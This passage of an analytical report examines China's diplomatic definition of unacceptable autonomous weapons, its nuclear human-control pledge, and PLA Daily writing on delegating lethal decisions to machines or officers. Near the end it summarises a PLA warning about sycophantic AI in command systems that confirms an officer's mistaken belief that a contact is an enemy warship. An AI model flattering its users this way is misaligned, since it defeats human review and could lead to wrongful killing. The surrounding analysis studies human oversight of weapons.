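Some weapons fall into neither category. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. A weapon that nobody can stop but that attacks only warships and never learns would not be acceptable, but the proposed ban would not cover it either, because it lacks two of the required traits. China has not explained what should happen to such weapons. For acceptable weapons, it wants each country to choose its own measures "based on their own national situation".

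China's paper does not specify where in an attack a human is needed, either. It divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that autonomy "at certain links" need not make a weapon indiscriminate. That is true of a drone that only observes, but the argument is much less reassuring if the decision is autonomous, which China does not rule out.

In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) judged that the definition sets an extremely high threshold, but the Chinese diplomats they interviewed denied that it is too narrow. In a passage quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the diplomats argued that fast technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a fair reply about autonomy,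 but it does not explain why a weapon without oversight should also have to kill indiscriminately and evolve before states ban it.

In the same year, seven European states proposed a ban with fewer conditions. They would outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate the rest, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. That threshold is also high, but a weapon could meet it without being indiscriminate or able to learn.

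### Applying the definition to a recallable munition

Suppose the PLA buys a loitering munition, a small drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. A crew sends it over a stretch of sea. The munition compares the ships it detects with a stored library, selects an enemy warship and attacks. An operator watches on a screen and can recall it until the last few seconds, but nobody approves the target. Its software stays the same after launch.

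| Trait | Munition with recall | Same munition without recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguable, since an operator supervises | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it attacks only warships | No |
| Evolution | No | No |
| Would China's proposal ban it? | No | No |

China's proposal would leave the recallable munition legal, and would even count it as acceptable if the recall worked and the software could tell ships apart well enough to satisfy the laws of war. But no human approves the attack, so the PLA would have delegated a lethal decision to a machine. It could deploy thousands of these munitions while Chinese diplomats truthfully repeated that people can suspend China's weapons.

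If the munition cannot be recalled, no human approves its attack or can stop it, yet the ban would still not cover it. Jamming could also make a recallable munition impossible to recall in mid-flight. China could prevent such an attack by requiring the munition to abandon it whenever contact is lost, but its 2022 paper includes no such requirement.

Kania quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an artificial intelligence weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The invented munition fits that definition well. The dictionary is old, but Chinese officers may have quite different machines in mind than Chinese diplomats do when they discuss autonomous weapons.

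### Votes and the 2026 conference

On 6 November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute article reports that 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. A month earlier, China had told the same committee that it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", meaning once states agree on how to define the weapons and what the rules should cover.

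China says agreement on definitions must come before it fulfills its promise. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member, including China, can delay that agreement. This gives China a good deal of influence over when it has to act on the promise. By abstaining, China did not withdraw the promise, but it also did not move closer to fulfilling it.

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The draft at the start of the week, which a clear majority supported, was a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had been removed by half past three in the morning.

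Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. Since any state could have blocked the result, China at least tolerated it. China had also welcomed the expert group's report in September. But because two other governments did the blocking, China never had to reveal whether it would have accepted a mandate to negotiate a ban.

China's official statements are more supportive of a treaty on autonomous weapons than those of the United States. This does not necessarily mean that China is more reluctant to delegate lethal decisions, since a country gives up little by supporting a treaty that bans nothing its own military wants.

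### The nuclear pledge

China's clearest commitment to human control is also its narrowest, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Under the UN papers, by contrast, somebody would only need to be able to interrupt a weapon already in action.

The pledge still leaves room for a great deal of AI around that decision. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* lists early warning, command and control, and decision-making among Chinese interests in military AI, for both nuclear and conventional forces. Before the pledge, Chinese researchers quoted by Su and Yuan had described three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and assisting decisions, improving command systems, and building launchers with more autonomy. They were surveying what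 was possible, so their list is not evidence of a PLA plan. The pledge would rule out a launcher that fired without a human decision, but it would allow software that warned Xi of an attack and left him a few minutes to respond, with perhaps little besides that warning to go on.

The pledge does not cover non-nuclear weapons. The hypothetical munition could sink a destroyer without breaching it, and an underwater drone could do the same to an American submarine that it had selected as a target. If the submarine carried nuclear missiles, the attack might start a nuclear war, which the pledge is meant to keep under human control. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry that autonomous weapons better at finding and tracking an adversary's nuclear forces could weaken its ability to strike back and shorten the time for decisions.

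The pledge does little to show which of the two theses is right. Under the control thesis, Xi would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the substitution thesis, he distrusts his subordinates, which gives him no reason to replace himself with a machine. However, a leader who doubted that his officers would retaliate after his death might want a machine to do it automatically. The pledge would rule that out, so it is slight evidence against the most extreme form of substitution.

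### How far the statements separate the two theses

China promises human control without specifying who would exercise it. A leadership that distrusted its captains could let only the theatre headquarters recall a weapon and still keep every commitment in the 2021 and 2022 papers. These statements are therefore about as likely under the substitution thesis as under the control thesis.

The narrow definition is slightly more informative. If the Party had resolved never to let machines choose targets, it would lose little from a broad ban, which would also restrict the Americans. China's choice of a narrow ban suggests that it wants to keep the option open. But this is evidence against only the strictest version of the control thesis. Metcalf expects the PLA to deploy autonomous weapons once it can control them, and a Party planning to do that would also want to keep the option open. The United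 States has also resisted binding rules, so China's wish for freedom of action can be explained without reference to Chinese politics.

China would make most of these statements for diplomatic reasons, whatever its military was willing to do. Kania suggests that China may be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about such weapons. She adds that the PLA treats international law partly as a way to restrict its opponents. Jiang's remarks in March 2026 fit that account well, since they were a response to a question about American conduct.

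Public commitments can bind governments even when they made them for selfish reasons. Kania cites research by Iain Johnston showing that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control agreements that limited its own forces, though she considers its record on cyber issues mixed. Foreign governments can quote China's words back to it. Inside China, an engineer or military lawyer who objected to a munition without a recall link could point to a position the state has defended for years. The PLA also has its own reasons to want weapons it can stop.

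The reply works best for the promise that people can suspend a weapon, because engineers can build a recall link and test it. A promise of undefined "human control" is much harder to violate, so it is much less likely to restrain anyone. Enforcement is weak in both cases, because foreign governments cannot easily hold China to a promise if they never learn that it was broken. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges China to review the legality of new weapons, but the Lieber Institute article criticizes China for revealing very little about its reviews.

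Even if the promise is fully binding, it would only ensure that humans could recall the PLA's autonomous weapons. This would make the weapons safer than ones nobody could stop, but they could still select which people to kill.

### Statements that would be informative

China's legal review of a single loitering munition, published without the technical details, would be far more useful than another declaration. The reviewers would have had to consider whether a person approves each target, what the munition does when it loses contact and who can cancel an attack. If they required operator approval even though tests had shown the software to be reliable, that would favour the control thesis, because immature technology could not explain the caution. If they let the munition choose ships and gave the local crew no say, that would favour substitution.

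China could also specify what form human approval must take, for example by announcing that an officer must approve each attack on a crewed ship and that a weapon which loses contact before approval must break off. Under such a rule, heavy jamming would make many of the PLA's drones useless against ships. A leadership that planned to replace its officers' judgement would be much less likely to accept that limitation than to repeat a phrase about human control. Analysts would still need some supporting evidence from training or equipment, because a government can also lie about a specific rule.

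A change in China's definition would be the easiest of these signs to spot, because China would have to present it in Geneva. If China dropped indiscriminate killing and evolution from its criteria, its ban would cover the munition that cannot be recalled. To cover the recallable version, China would also have to drop impossibility of termination and make clear that supervision alone does not count as human control.

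If China dropped its requirement that people be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time, it would probably be preparing for weapons that fight without a radio link. Jamming and distrust of officers could explain this equally well. Distrust would be the better explanation if the PLA did not also let its captains fight when out of contact.

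## What Chinese military writers say about humans and machines

Chinese officers and military academics who write about artificial intelligence write mainly for other Chinese officers, so they have less reason than diplomats to reassure foreign governments. They also go into more detail, because anyone writing about command has to explain which decisions the commander keeps, while a diplomat can promise "human control" without defining it. Most of these writers leave the direction of a war to people, but they agree much less about whether a person or a machine should select a particular ship and sink it.

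### How much authority each text carries

Teaching texts matter most, because the PLA uses them to train its future commanders. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, revised in 2020 under chief editor Xiao Tianliang, a lieutenant general and vice president of the university. The book shows what the PLA wants rising officers to learn, but it does not issue orders or set rules of engagement.

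Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 edition of the textbook as treating AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than delegate them. That would fit both the control thesis and substitution, since a headquarters that decides faster has less need of the officers below it. Support for this reading is thin, because Mayer cites the scholar M. T. Fravel for it and no passage of the textbook.

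Theory articles in the PLA Daily come next. Metcalf gives them implicit authority because the Party vets the newspaper and the PLA distributes it throughout the force. Some military newspaper articles resemble lessons. Zhang Long's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was part of a People's Navy series meant to help sailors understand intelligent warfare and Xi's call for unmanned combat forces. Publication shows that an officer can safely hold and repeat a view, but not that the PLA has adopted it. A newspaper that prints several theory articles a week has room for speculation.

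Papers in academic journals have the least authority, though they are often the most technical. Metcalf describes one on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons by scientists at the National University of Defense Technology. The scientists cited only foreign works, but the PLA funded the research, and papers like this show which problems the PLA funds people to study.

Xi's words carry more authority than all three. In July 2026 he told an AI conference in China that people must always keep AI under their control. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by Xinhua reporters that the PLA's news site republished, applies his speech to law, technical standards and international cooperation, and does not mention weapons. But any military writer can now repeat the phrase without risk, so its use in later articles is poor evidence of what the writer thinks.

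### Counting promises of human command

Lim's study, the largest of these texts, covers more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, then searched their full text for combinations of words and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. Typical wording included "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". No person or automated classifier sorted the articles individually, so the counts measure how often a kind of phrase appears.

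| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The number of articles rose from 45 to 153 mostly because the newspaper wrote more about AI. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would still have been about 117 such articles in 2025. The growth in AI coverage therefore explains about 72 of the 108 extra articles, and the higher share explains about 36.

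Even that may overstate the change. Lim reports that articles linking AI to command, where the question of who decides would naturally come up, roughly tripled over the same years. Relative to those articles, the promise of human authority became only about a tenth more common. If the articles were independent, a gap like that between 4.7% and 6.1% would occur by chance about one time in ten. Articles that pass through the same editors are not independent, so the probability is probably higher.

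The figures establish, as Lim claims, that growing enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message. They do not show that the PLA has become more reluctant to delegate decisions to machines, or that the other 94% of AI articles in 2025 accepted such delegation. An article about supply robots, for example, need not discuss who authorises an attack.

The articles give fairly constant reasons. A 2018 article called the human the "leading factor" in war, however far AI advances. One from 2025 argued that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. If responsibility is the real objection, better software will not remove it. But the objection does not necessarily rule out letting drones choose which ships to attack, because a commander can still take responsibility for sending them into a marked area of sea.

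### Command for people, fighting for machines

In smaller surveys, analysts could look at what each writer meant, and they found that writers promised human command mostly at the upper levels. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, covers 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 by outlets tied to the Party, the government and the PLA. The writers generally wanted people in command at the strategic level and accepted looser control at the tactical level. A minority expected full autonomy.

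In the case of the drone and the enemy destroyer, whether to fight the United States is a strategic decision, and which warship the drone hits is a tactical one. A writer who holds the common view in CNA's survey could promise that humans will command and still let the drone choose its target.

Japan's defence research institute, NIDS (2022), found the same division of labour in Chinese thinking. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting at the front, and people would withdraw to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns. NIDS also describes an expectation that AI and officers will make command decisions jointly, each making up for the other's weaknesses, so the division is somewhat less clear even in command.

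In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025) reviewed all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Just over a third (132) dealt with military uses of AI. Forty discussed decision-making and 27 discussed unmanned weapons.

Some of the writers on decision-making expect AI to take over in phases. At first, a commander preparing an operation asks a language model about similar past wars. Later, the model turns the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the last phase, AI is used at every stage from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. The writers think this last phase is likely, and cite AI's results in the American bar exam and a biology olympiad as a sign that it could surpass most commanders. Those results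 are weak evidence, because a bar exam covers a set syllabus and doesn't test decisions against an enemy.

Still, the claim that a machine could do better than most commanders is about as close as the PLA Daily comes to the substitution thesis. The claim is about skill, not loyalty, and it compares machines with commanders in general rather than describing China's own commanders as weak.

Other writers in the same year were much more cautious. They warned of weapons slipping out of control, biased training data, unintended first strikes, and battles too fast for political leaders to follow. Some asked for a human in the loop. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well and is betting on AI anyway.

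Much of this caution looks more like a judgement about immature technology than a principle about the Party or about killing. One argument Takagi found is that humans will rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future because AI cannot surpass human intelligence until a "technological singularity" arrives. A writer who would keep people in charge only because AI is not yet good enough has given no reason to keep them there once it is.

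### The "right to fire"

In March 2021 the PLA Daily printed a debate on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. According to Metcalf, the first contributor, S. Liang, thought that they eventually would, and that nearly all combat would be unmanned and few people would die. The second, H. J. Hong, replied that humans had to control combat even if the battlefield was unmanned. He or she pointed to the civilians killed by American drones and argued that humans must keep the "right to fire" of intelligentized weapons. The column ended with a statement that many questions remained open.

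Metcalf takes the sharp disagreement as a sign that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not yet decided the question. That seems right up to a point. Nothing appears in the newspaper without approval, so in early 2021 contributors apparently did not have to follow a fixed line. But a staged debate is also a good way to teach, and the editors might have printed one even if they already knew the answer.

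The two contributors also disagreed less than it seems. Liang wrote about who would do the fighting and Hong about who would control it, so a fleet of drones whose operators approve every shot would satisfy both. Hong's phrase is valuable because it concerns the use of a weapon, while most promises of human authority concern command. Read strictly, it would require a person to approve the attack on the destroyer. But Hong also wanted unmanned weapons to operate "according to human assumptions", and someone who programs a drone with a list of permitted targets might claim to have done that.

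Chinese military writers had earlier explained why the question is hard. In 2020 two PLA Daily writers, Wu and Qiao, worried that when a smart weapon makes a mistake, responsibility spreads across its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors, so nobody clearly bears it. In a 2019 journal paper, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked who would answer for a weapon that destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also listed the danger that a superintelligence might enslave humanity, so their paper is of little use for predicting the next generation of drones.

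By 2022 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, was also printing forecasts of looser control. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter, 2022) summarises an article whose author argued that technology would push militaries towards a human on the loop in the command of autonomous weapons, and treated the human in the loop as an intermediate stage. This amounted to a forecast that militaries would delegate lethal decisions, but it was only a forecast and concerned militaries in general. The same issue describes another PLA Daily article, by a researcher at the PLA's naval research academy, who expected people to remain essential in developing unmanned systems and in planning and carrying out their operations.

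### The articles of autumn 2026

In the newest articles, a single author can promise human authority and describe its removal within a few paragraphs. In October 2026, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the National Defense University's joint operations college wrote about foreign armies in *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, an article on how AI is reshaping command support. They report that many militaries are building headquarters in which AI helps work out plans and humans make the final decision. One example is Marichka, a Ukrainian planning tool that drafts several courses of action while the commander still chooses the objective, timing and forces.

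Li and Ji give humans a smaller role when they discuss firepower. They write that commanders of Russian Geran-2 and Lancet drones need only mark out an area and set limits, after which the drones search for targets and attack by themselves. This delegates a lethal decision to the machine, and Li and Ji present it as a success that saves manpower. They note that Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters, was controversial because of the risk to civilians. They also ask for human review and a traceable chain of responsibility, but they do so in the passage on assessing damage after a strike.

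PLA writers often make points through foreign examples, so the passage on Russian drones may be advice. It may also just report on a war that every military is studying, and there is no way to determine from the passage which was intended.

In November, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng went further and wrote about combat systems in general. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, on how such systems evolve as they take in AI, they argue that central control is too slow for intelligentized war. They say commanders should focus on writing common rules of engagement, limits of authority and a logic for coordination in advance. Through these rules, commanders would hand the power to decide to a mass of "micro decision centres", which would sense, judge, decide and act by themselves.

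Sheng and colleagues expect people to begin in the loop, approving actions level by level, then move onto the loop to supervise, and possibly end up out of it. Yet in the same paragraph they describe the human as the designer of the rules and the "final arbiter". Someone out of the loop cannot arbitrate an attack while it is happening, so the two ideas are consistent only if "final" means that people decide beforehand what the machines may do, or judge afterwards what they did.

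The article also shows how counting keywords can mislead. Lim's list of phrases that affirm the commander's authority includes "human-in-the-loop". Sheng and colleagues use that phrase, and call people the final arbiter, in a passage about how humans may leave the loop. A search like Lim's, which covered articles only up to June, might well classify the article as supporting human control.

Sheng and colleagues note that responsibility becomes hard to assign when nobody can explain what a system did. They want every system tested before it enters service, human review of its output at points in the chain of decisions, and an automatic handover to a human when the system's confidence is low. The handover would help in doubtful cases, but a drone that mistook a ferry for a destroyer with 99% confidence would not hand over the decision.

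They also want combat systems to keep learning during a war, adapting "like a living organism". That goal is close to "evolution", one of the five traits China's diplomats use to define an unacceptable weapon, although a combat system includes more than a single weapon. The writers end by calling for military AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", the same words Xinhua's reporters used in July.

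It is not clear how many of the micro decision centres would be machines. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published twelve days later, describe a similar network whose nodes include individual soldiers and command posts as well as drones. All of them would observe and judge without waiting for orders, and would keep the basic cycle going if the enemy knocked out a command post. Zhang and Meng are writing about understanding the battlefield and do not say that a node may open fire. They want to spread judgement across the network so that it survives attack, a reason any military might share. Freedom for every node would loosen control over both officers and machines, so it favours neither thesis. The PLA Daily's 2026 articles on mission command, in which a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate, bear more directly on control over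 officers.

For top-level decisions, Zhang and Meng assign qualitative judgement to people and quantitative judgement to machines. Algorithms find patterns, estimate the enemy's likely moves and rank the options, while people make strategic judgements and weigh values. Zhang and Meng come close to the skill-based version of the substitution thesis when they write that commanders can consult a large model that draws on past wars, exercises and training, which removes the limits on passing experience between generations. In their account, the art of command, which once belonged to a few gifted people, becomes a resource that the whole system can store and improve.

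That promise would appeal to a military that has little combat experience and has lost its most experienced leaders. Zhang and Meng present machines as a remedy for the shortage of good commanders, which is half of what the substitution thesis claims. However, they do not mention the purges, and the commander in their account still decides.

Other articles from the same weeks give machines a smaller role or express more concern about them. The PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), on how AI adds to military power, described AI as strengthening every step of an operation. Two days later, the PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) warned that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. On 3 December, the PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) assigned calculation, pattern recognition and the handling of large amounts of data to algorithms. It reserved understanding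 complex situations, making value judgements and bearing ultimate responsibility for people, and called human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war.

Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* summarises the newspaper's earlier warning about AI that flatters its users. In that warning, machines already do a large share of the work, with generative AI entering command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

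This warning casts doubt on the usual promise to keep a commander in charge, which is a safeguard only if the commander and the software make different mistakes. If the software learns to agree with its user, an officer who wrongly believes that a contact is a destroyer will see that belief confirmed on the screen. The officer will then approve the attack in good faith, while following every rule about human approval.

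### Why the Party hardly appears

Writers in the Party's own military newspaper rarely defend human command on political grounds, such as that the Party must command the gun even when the gun is a robot, or that an algorithm cannot be loyal. Lim found that articles defending human command mentioned commanders, battlefields and chains of command well over 20 times as often as Party leadership or political control. One would expect more political arguments if the Party's demand for control were what kept lethal decisions with people.

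Lim does not compare this ratio with the ratio for other weapons. Articles on artillery or submarines might also contain 20 operational arguments for every political one, since articles about tactics focus on operations. In that case, the ratio would only reflect how officers write about war in general. A much lower ratio for other weapons would suggest that writers avoid discussing the Party when the subject is AI.

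Chinese military writers may say little about the Party's role because Xi himself ordered the PLA to speed up intelligentization, and an officer who wrote that intelligent weapons threaten the Party's control would be criticising his programme. Metcalf's possible explanation, that writers take the Party's role for granted, is less convincing, because officers also take the Party's leadership for granted when they write about loyalty, yet they mention it there all the time.

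Some arguments may also concern Party control without mentioning the Party. The Party controls officers largely by holding them responsible, so the argument that a machine can't bear responsibility for war protects that means of control, even when it is made in professional terms. Lim similarly cautions that the count measures the language of an argument, not its purpose.

The absence of Party arguments therefore counts slightly against the control thesis. If that absence were 1.5 times as likely under substitution as under control, which is probably a high estimate, an analyst who initially gave the control thesis a 50% chance would lower it to 40%.

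### Officers with something to lose

Most of those who defend the commander's role are officers or academics who teach officers. Lim suggests they may be protecting their profession's standing from algorithms or political interference. This would explain why they vigorously defend the commander's authority over plans and campaigns but show much less interest in whether a drone operator approves each target. If they were mainly worried about machines killing people, one would expect them to focus more on the drone operator.

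These arguments can be self-interested and still be right. Commanders know things about war that programmers do not, and the warnings about bad data and hidden uncertainty are sensible. The same pattern could also arise without self-interest, because planning a campaign is harder to automate than recognising a ship.

If officers really are defending themselves against a threat, that would mildly support the substitution thesis. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October PLA Daily article on the momentum of military AI, opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight almost by force, and often against the commander's will. For officers raised on Marxism, Engels is an authoritative source for the view that their reluctance will not stop the change.

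The timing fits less well, because the newspaper was already insisting on human command in 2018, nearly eight years before Xi removed his last experienced generals. The leadership also controls the newspaper, so if it had decided to replace its commanders' judgement with software, it could have told the editors to stop printing promises that this would never happen. It let them continue, which suggests that it either agrees with the officers or finds the promise useful and does not feel bound by it.

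### What silence can show

Lim found no article among the newspaper's roughly 57,000 suggesting that officers frightened by the purges might falsify the reports from which military AI will learn. The newspaper does discuss both data quality and dishonesty. About 340 articles connect AI with the quality of its data, and the yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. One writer warned that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the next six months, and the military's new disciplinary rules warn against fabricated training results.

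The silence may mean that nobody in the PLA has seen the connection, or that many have but no editor would let them blame the chairman's campaign in his own newspaper. If censors would stop every such article, we would see the same silence either way, so it would not favor either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1). Lim accepts that open sources cannot settle the question, but argues that an army that cannot name a problem in its press cannot debate it or train against it there. That is true of the press, but the PLA also does research that it keeps from outsiders, and its officers may be franker in it.

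Lim also treats the newspaper's lack of support for substitution as a reason to doubt that the policy will succeed. But this lack of support is very weak evidence about whether the leadership wants substitution. No officer could publish an article saying that Xi distrusts his generals and hopes to replace them with software, so both theses predict that no such article will appear.

It is more revealing that writers don't demand that a person approve every attack by an unmanned weapon, although they could do so safely. Hong came close in 2021, and a writer today could quote both Xi and the defence ministry in support. Sheng and colleagues had those quotations available, but they asked for humans to have final control and then described a future in which humans leave the loop. If the Central Military Commission had firmly decided that machines must never choose whom to kill, its editors would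 probably not have let that paragraph through.

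## How much discretion human officers are given

The substitution thesis predicts that PLA drones will gain a freedom that captains do not. Testing it requires knowing what the PLA lets its officers decide, so a drone that chose which warship to sink would not by itself confirm the thesis. The PLA's newspaper discussed officers' discretion at length in 2026.

### Mission command and the Party

Mission command lets subordinates decide how to carry out their orders. *The PLA and Mission Command* (Wortzel, 2024) traces it to Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, who saw that officers at the front often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German army wrote it into its drill regulations in 1888. A Chinese fleet headquarters that followed it might tell a captain to keep enemy warships out of a strait until Friday and let the captain choose which ships to attack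 and when.

For a captain to use discretion, he has to believe that an honest mistake will not end his career, and his admiral has to believe that he understood the purpose of the order. Wortzel, a retired American colonel, doubts that the Party's system allows this trust. A captain who used his initiative and sank the wrong ship would have to explain himself to his political commissar. The two nominally share command, but in Wortzel's account the commissar tends to dominate because he controls promotions, awards and the security files on the commander.

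Some PLA officers are interested in mission command anyway. In 2022 four of them published a study of it in *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, which advises the Central Military Commission directly. They traced the American army's use of the idea from its 1905 field regulations onwards and implied that the PLA should consider it. Wortzel notes that they carefully protected themselves by citing Engels on people rather than weapons winning wars, Mao on the skill of commanders, and Xi on initiative.

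Mission command did not become PLA policy after the idea was published. Wortzel points to a PLA manual on joint mobile ground operations that tells commanders to be flexible but never mentions mission command or the commander's intent.

### The PLA Daily series of 2026

On 30 July 2026 a PLA Daily commentary called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations", meaning operations by units spread over a wide area. Units without real-time orders would have to decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intent. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, counts at least four articles since that date on giving frontline commanders more freedom.

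The most detailed piece, by Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin, appeared on 18 October. They complained that troops in recent conflicts missed chances to strike because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a frontline unit's authority should widen automatically under a sudden threat and narrow again once conditions settle. They also warned that precision weapons can easily find and hit a large, fixed command post. A unit that already holds authority can keep fighting after it loses its headquarters.

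The article's title means roughly "be good at drawing combat power from flexible command". In the PLA Daily's Chinese summary, centralized command is the premise, and "dynamic authorization" is one of several mechanisms that operate within it. Shi and Zhao would keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command, and they write that delegation has limits. That leaves mainly tactical decisions to delegate, such as whether to attack a particular ship.

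Suppose a Chinese captain who normally needs approval from headquarters to fire on a foreign warship sees missiles on his radar. Under the proposed rule, he could attack the ship that launched them without asking, but would need permission again once the danger had passed. Most navies already let a captain fire back in self-defence, so that alone would change little. The rule would change much more if it also let him attack a second warship that had not yet fired, and the complaint about missed chances suggests that Shi and Zhao have such attacks in mind.

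The captain's discretion also depends on who or what declares the threat. He gains real discretion if he declares it himself. If software in the theatre headquarters declares it and unlocks his missiles, headquarters keeps its control and exercises it faster. The word "automatically" fits a declaration by software at least as well as one by the captain.

On 2 November Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, of the Air Force Research Institute, described Delta, a Ukrainian system that gives frontline units shared targeting data. They wrote that troops using it can hit a target without asking for further approval if the target lies inside their assigned area and a superior delegated the authority beforehand. They explained that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower". The newspaper ran the article on its foreign-military page. Like the October article on Russian drones, it may be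 advice to the PLA or only a report on a foreign war.

### Officers, machines or both

All three articles would give the new authority to units and the people in them. Letting a captain fire without asking gives no discretion to a drone he launches, unless his orders also let it pick its own target. The series therefore proposes to loosen control over officers, which a leadership that wanted to replace their judgement would have little reason to want.

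The rule that Xu and Feng describe would nonetheless be easy to turn into code, because a drone can check whether a contact is inside a marked area and whether a superior has switched on permission to attack. Judging that the contact is an enemy warship is harder, and with Delta, troops still decide whether to strike. But written conditions for when a captain may attack without asking would also serve as most of a drone's instructions.

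In the same month, Sheng and colleagues proposed a similar freedom for machines in their article on "micro decision centres". Together, the proposals in the autumn articles would give both officers and machines more discretion, which favours neither thesis. But they come from different authors, and the PLA could adopt one without the other.

The need for faster decisions can be used to argue for relying more on machines or for giving officers more discretion. In May 2021 the PLA Daily put the time needed to observe, decide and act at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh found and struck targets almost at once. These figures compare very different kinds of attack, but the PLA Daily concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience had become "dull and slow" and that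 sensors, data and algorithms could help. The 2026 series also starts from the need for speed, but it calls on superiors to give their subordinates more freedom to decide.

### Initiative in training

Theory articles don't commit the PLA to anything, so reports from its units are a useful check, even though the same newspaper prints them. In June 2026 the PLA Daily reported on a sergeant in the 82nd Group Army whose company commander had ordered him to prepare "all" the equipment for a training course. The sergeant had the training gear ready in two or three days but left out the life jackets and first-aid kits because he assumed the order did not cover them. One contributor used the episode to urge soldiers to carry out orders "creatively", by which he meant filling gaps in line with the superior's intent, never acting independently. He also called for tolerance of mistakes that do not involve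 matters of principle.

Sergeants in every army sometimes forget equipment such as life jackets. Letting soldiers think ahead about equipment gives them modest initiative, but no say over whom to attack.

Three days later, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warned in the PLA Daily that commanders with precise information may interfere too much and suppress the initiative of those below them. Better networks let a captain see more of the battle, but they also let an admiral see what the captain sees and overrule him. Zhu and Cai advise a commander to match the detail of his orders to the task, the complexity of the battlefield and the ability of his subordinates. This advice is sensible, but it also lets a commander who doubts his subordinates justify keeping every decision himself.

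In August, PLA Daily reporters visited an air force missile unit in the north-western desert. A deputy company commander had assembled a 30-page exercise plan largely from old templates. At the first review, his colleagues covered it in red ink and asked what evidence supported the interception distances, how the unit would handle jamming and several attackers at once, and where the backup plans were. The plan went through more than ten versions. The unit now tests its commanders without a script and lists decisiveness in an emergency among the abilities they need. During one night march, a commander changed the route on the spot to hide from an "enemy" satellite.

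That commander made a decision without waiting for permission, but it was about where to drive, not whom to shoot. Part of the remedy for the bad plan was a more thorough one. An officer who follows a detailed procedure for every emergency has less to decide than one who knows only the purpose of the mission.

The reporters credit the improvement to "political rectification", the Party's campaign to correct the thinking and conduct of its officers. This suggests that a leadership unhappy with its officers can try to reform them, an option the substitution thesis tends to overlook. In the report, even a company's political instructor lies on the ground to trace an electronic fault, and he explains that an instructor who does not understand the equipment cannot take part in combat. The newspaper would praise the campaign whether or not it worked, but if Xi believes the praise, he has less reason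 to replace his officers with software.

### Evidence that officers still have to ask

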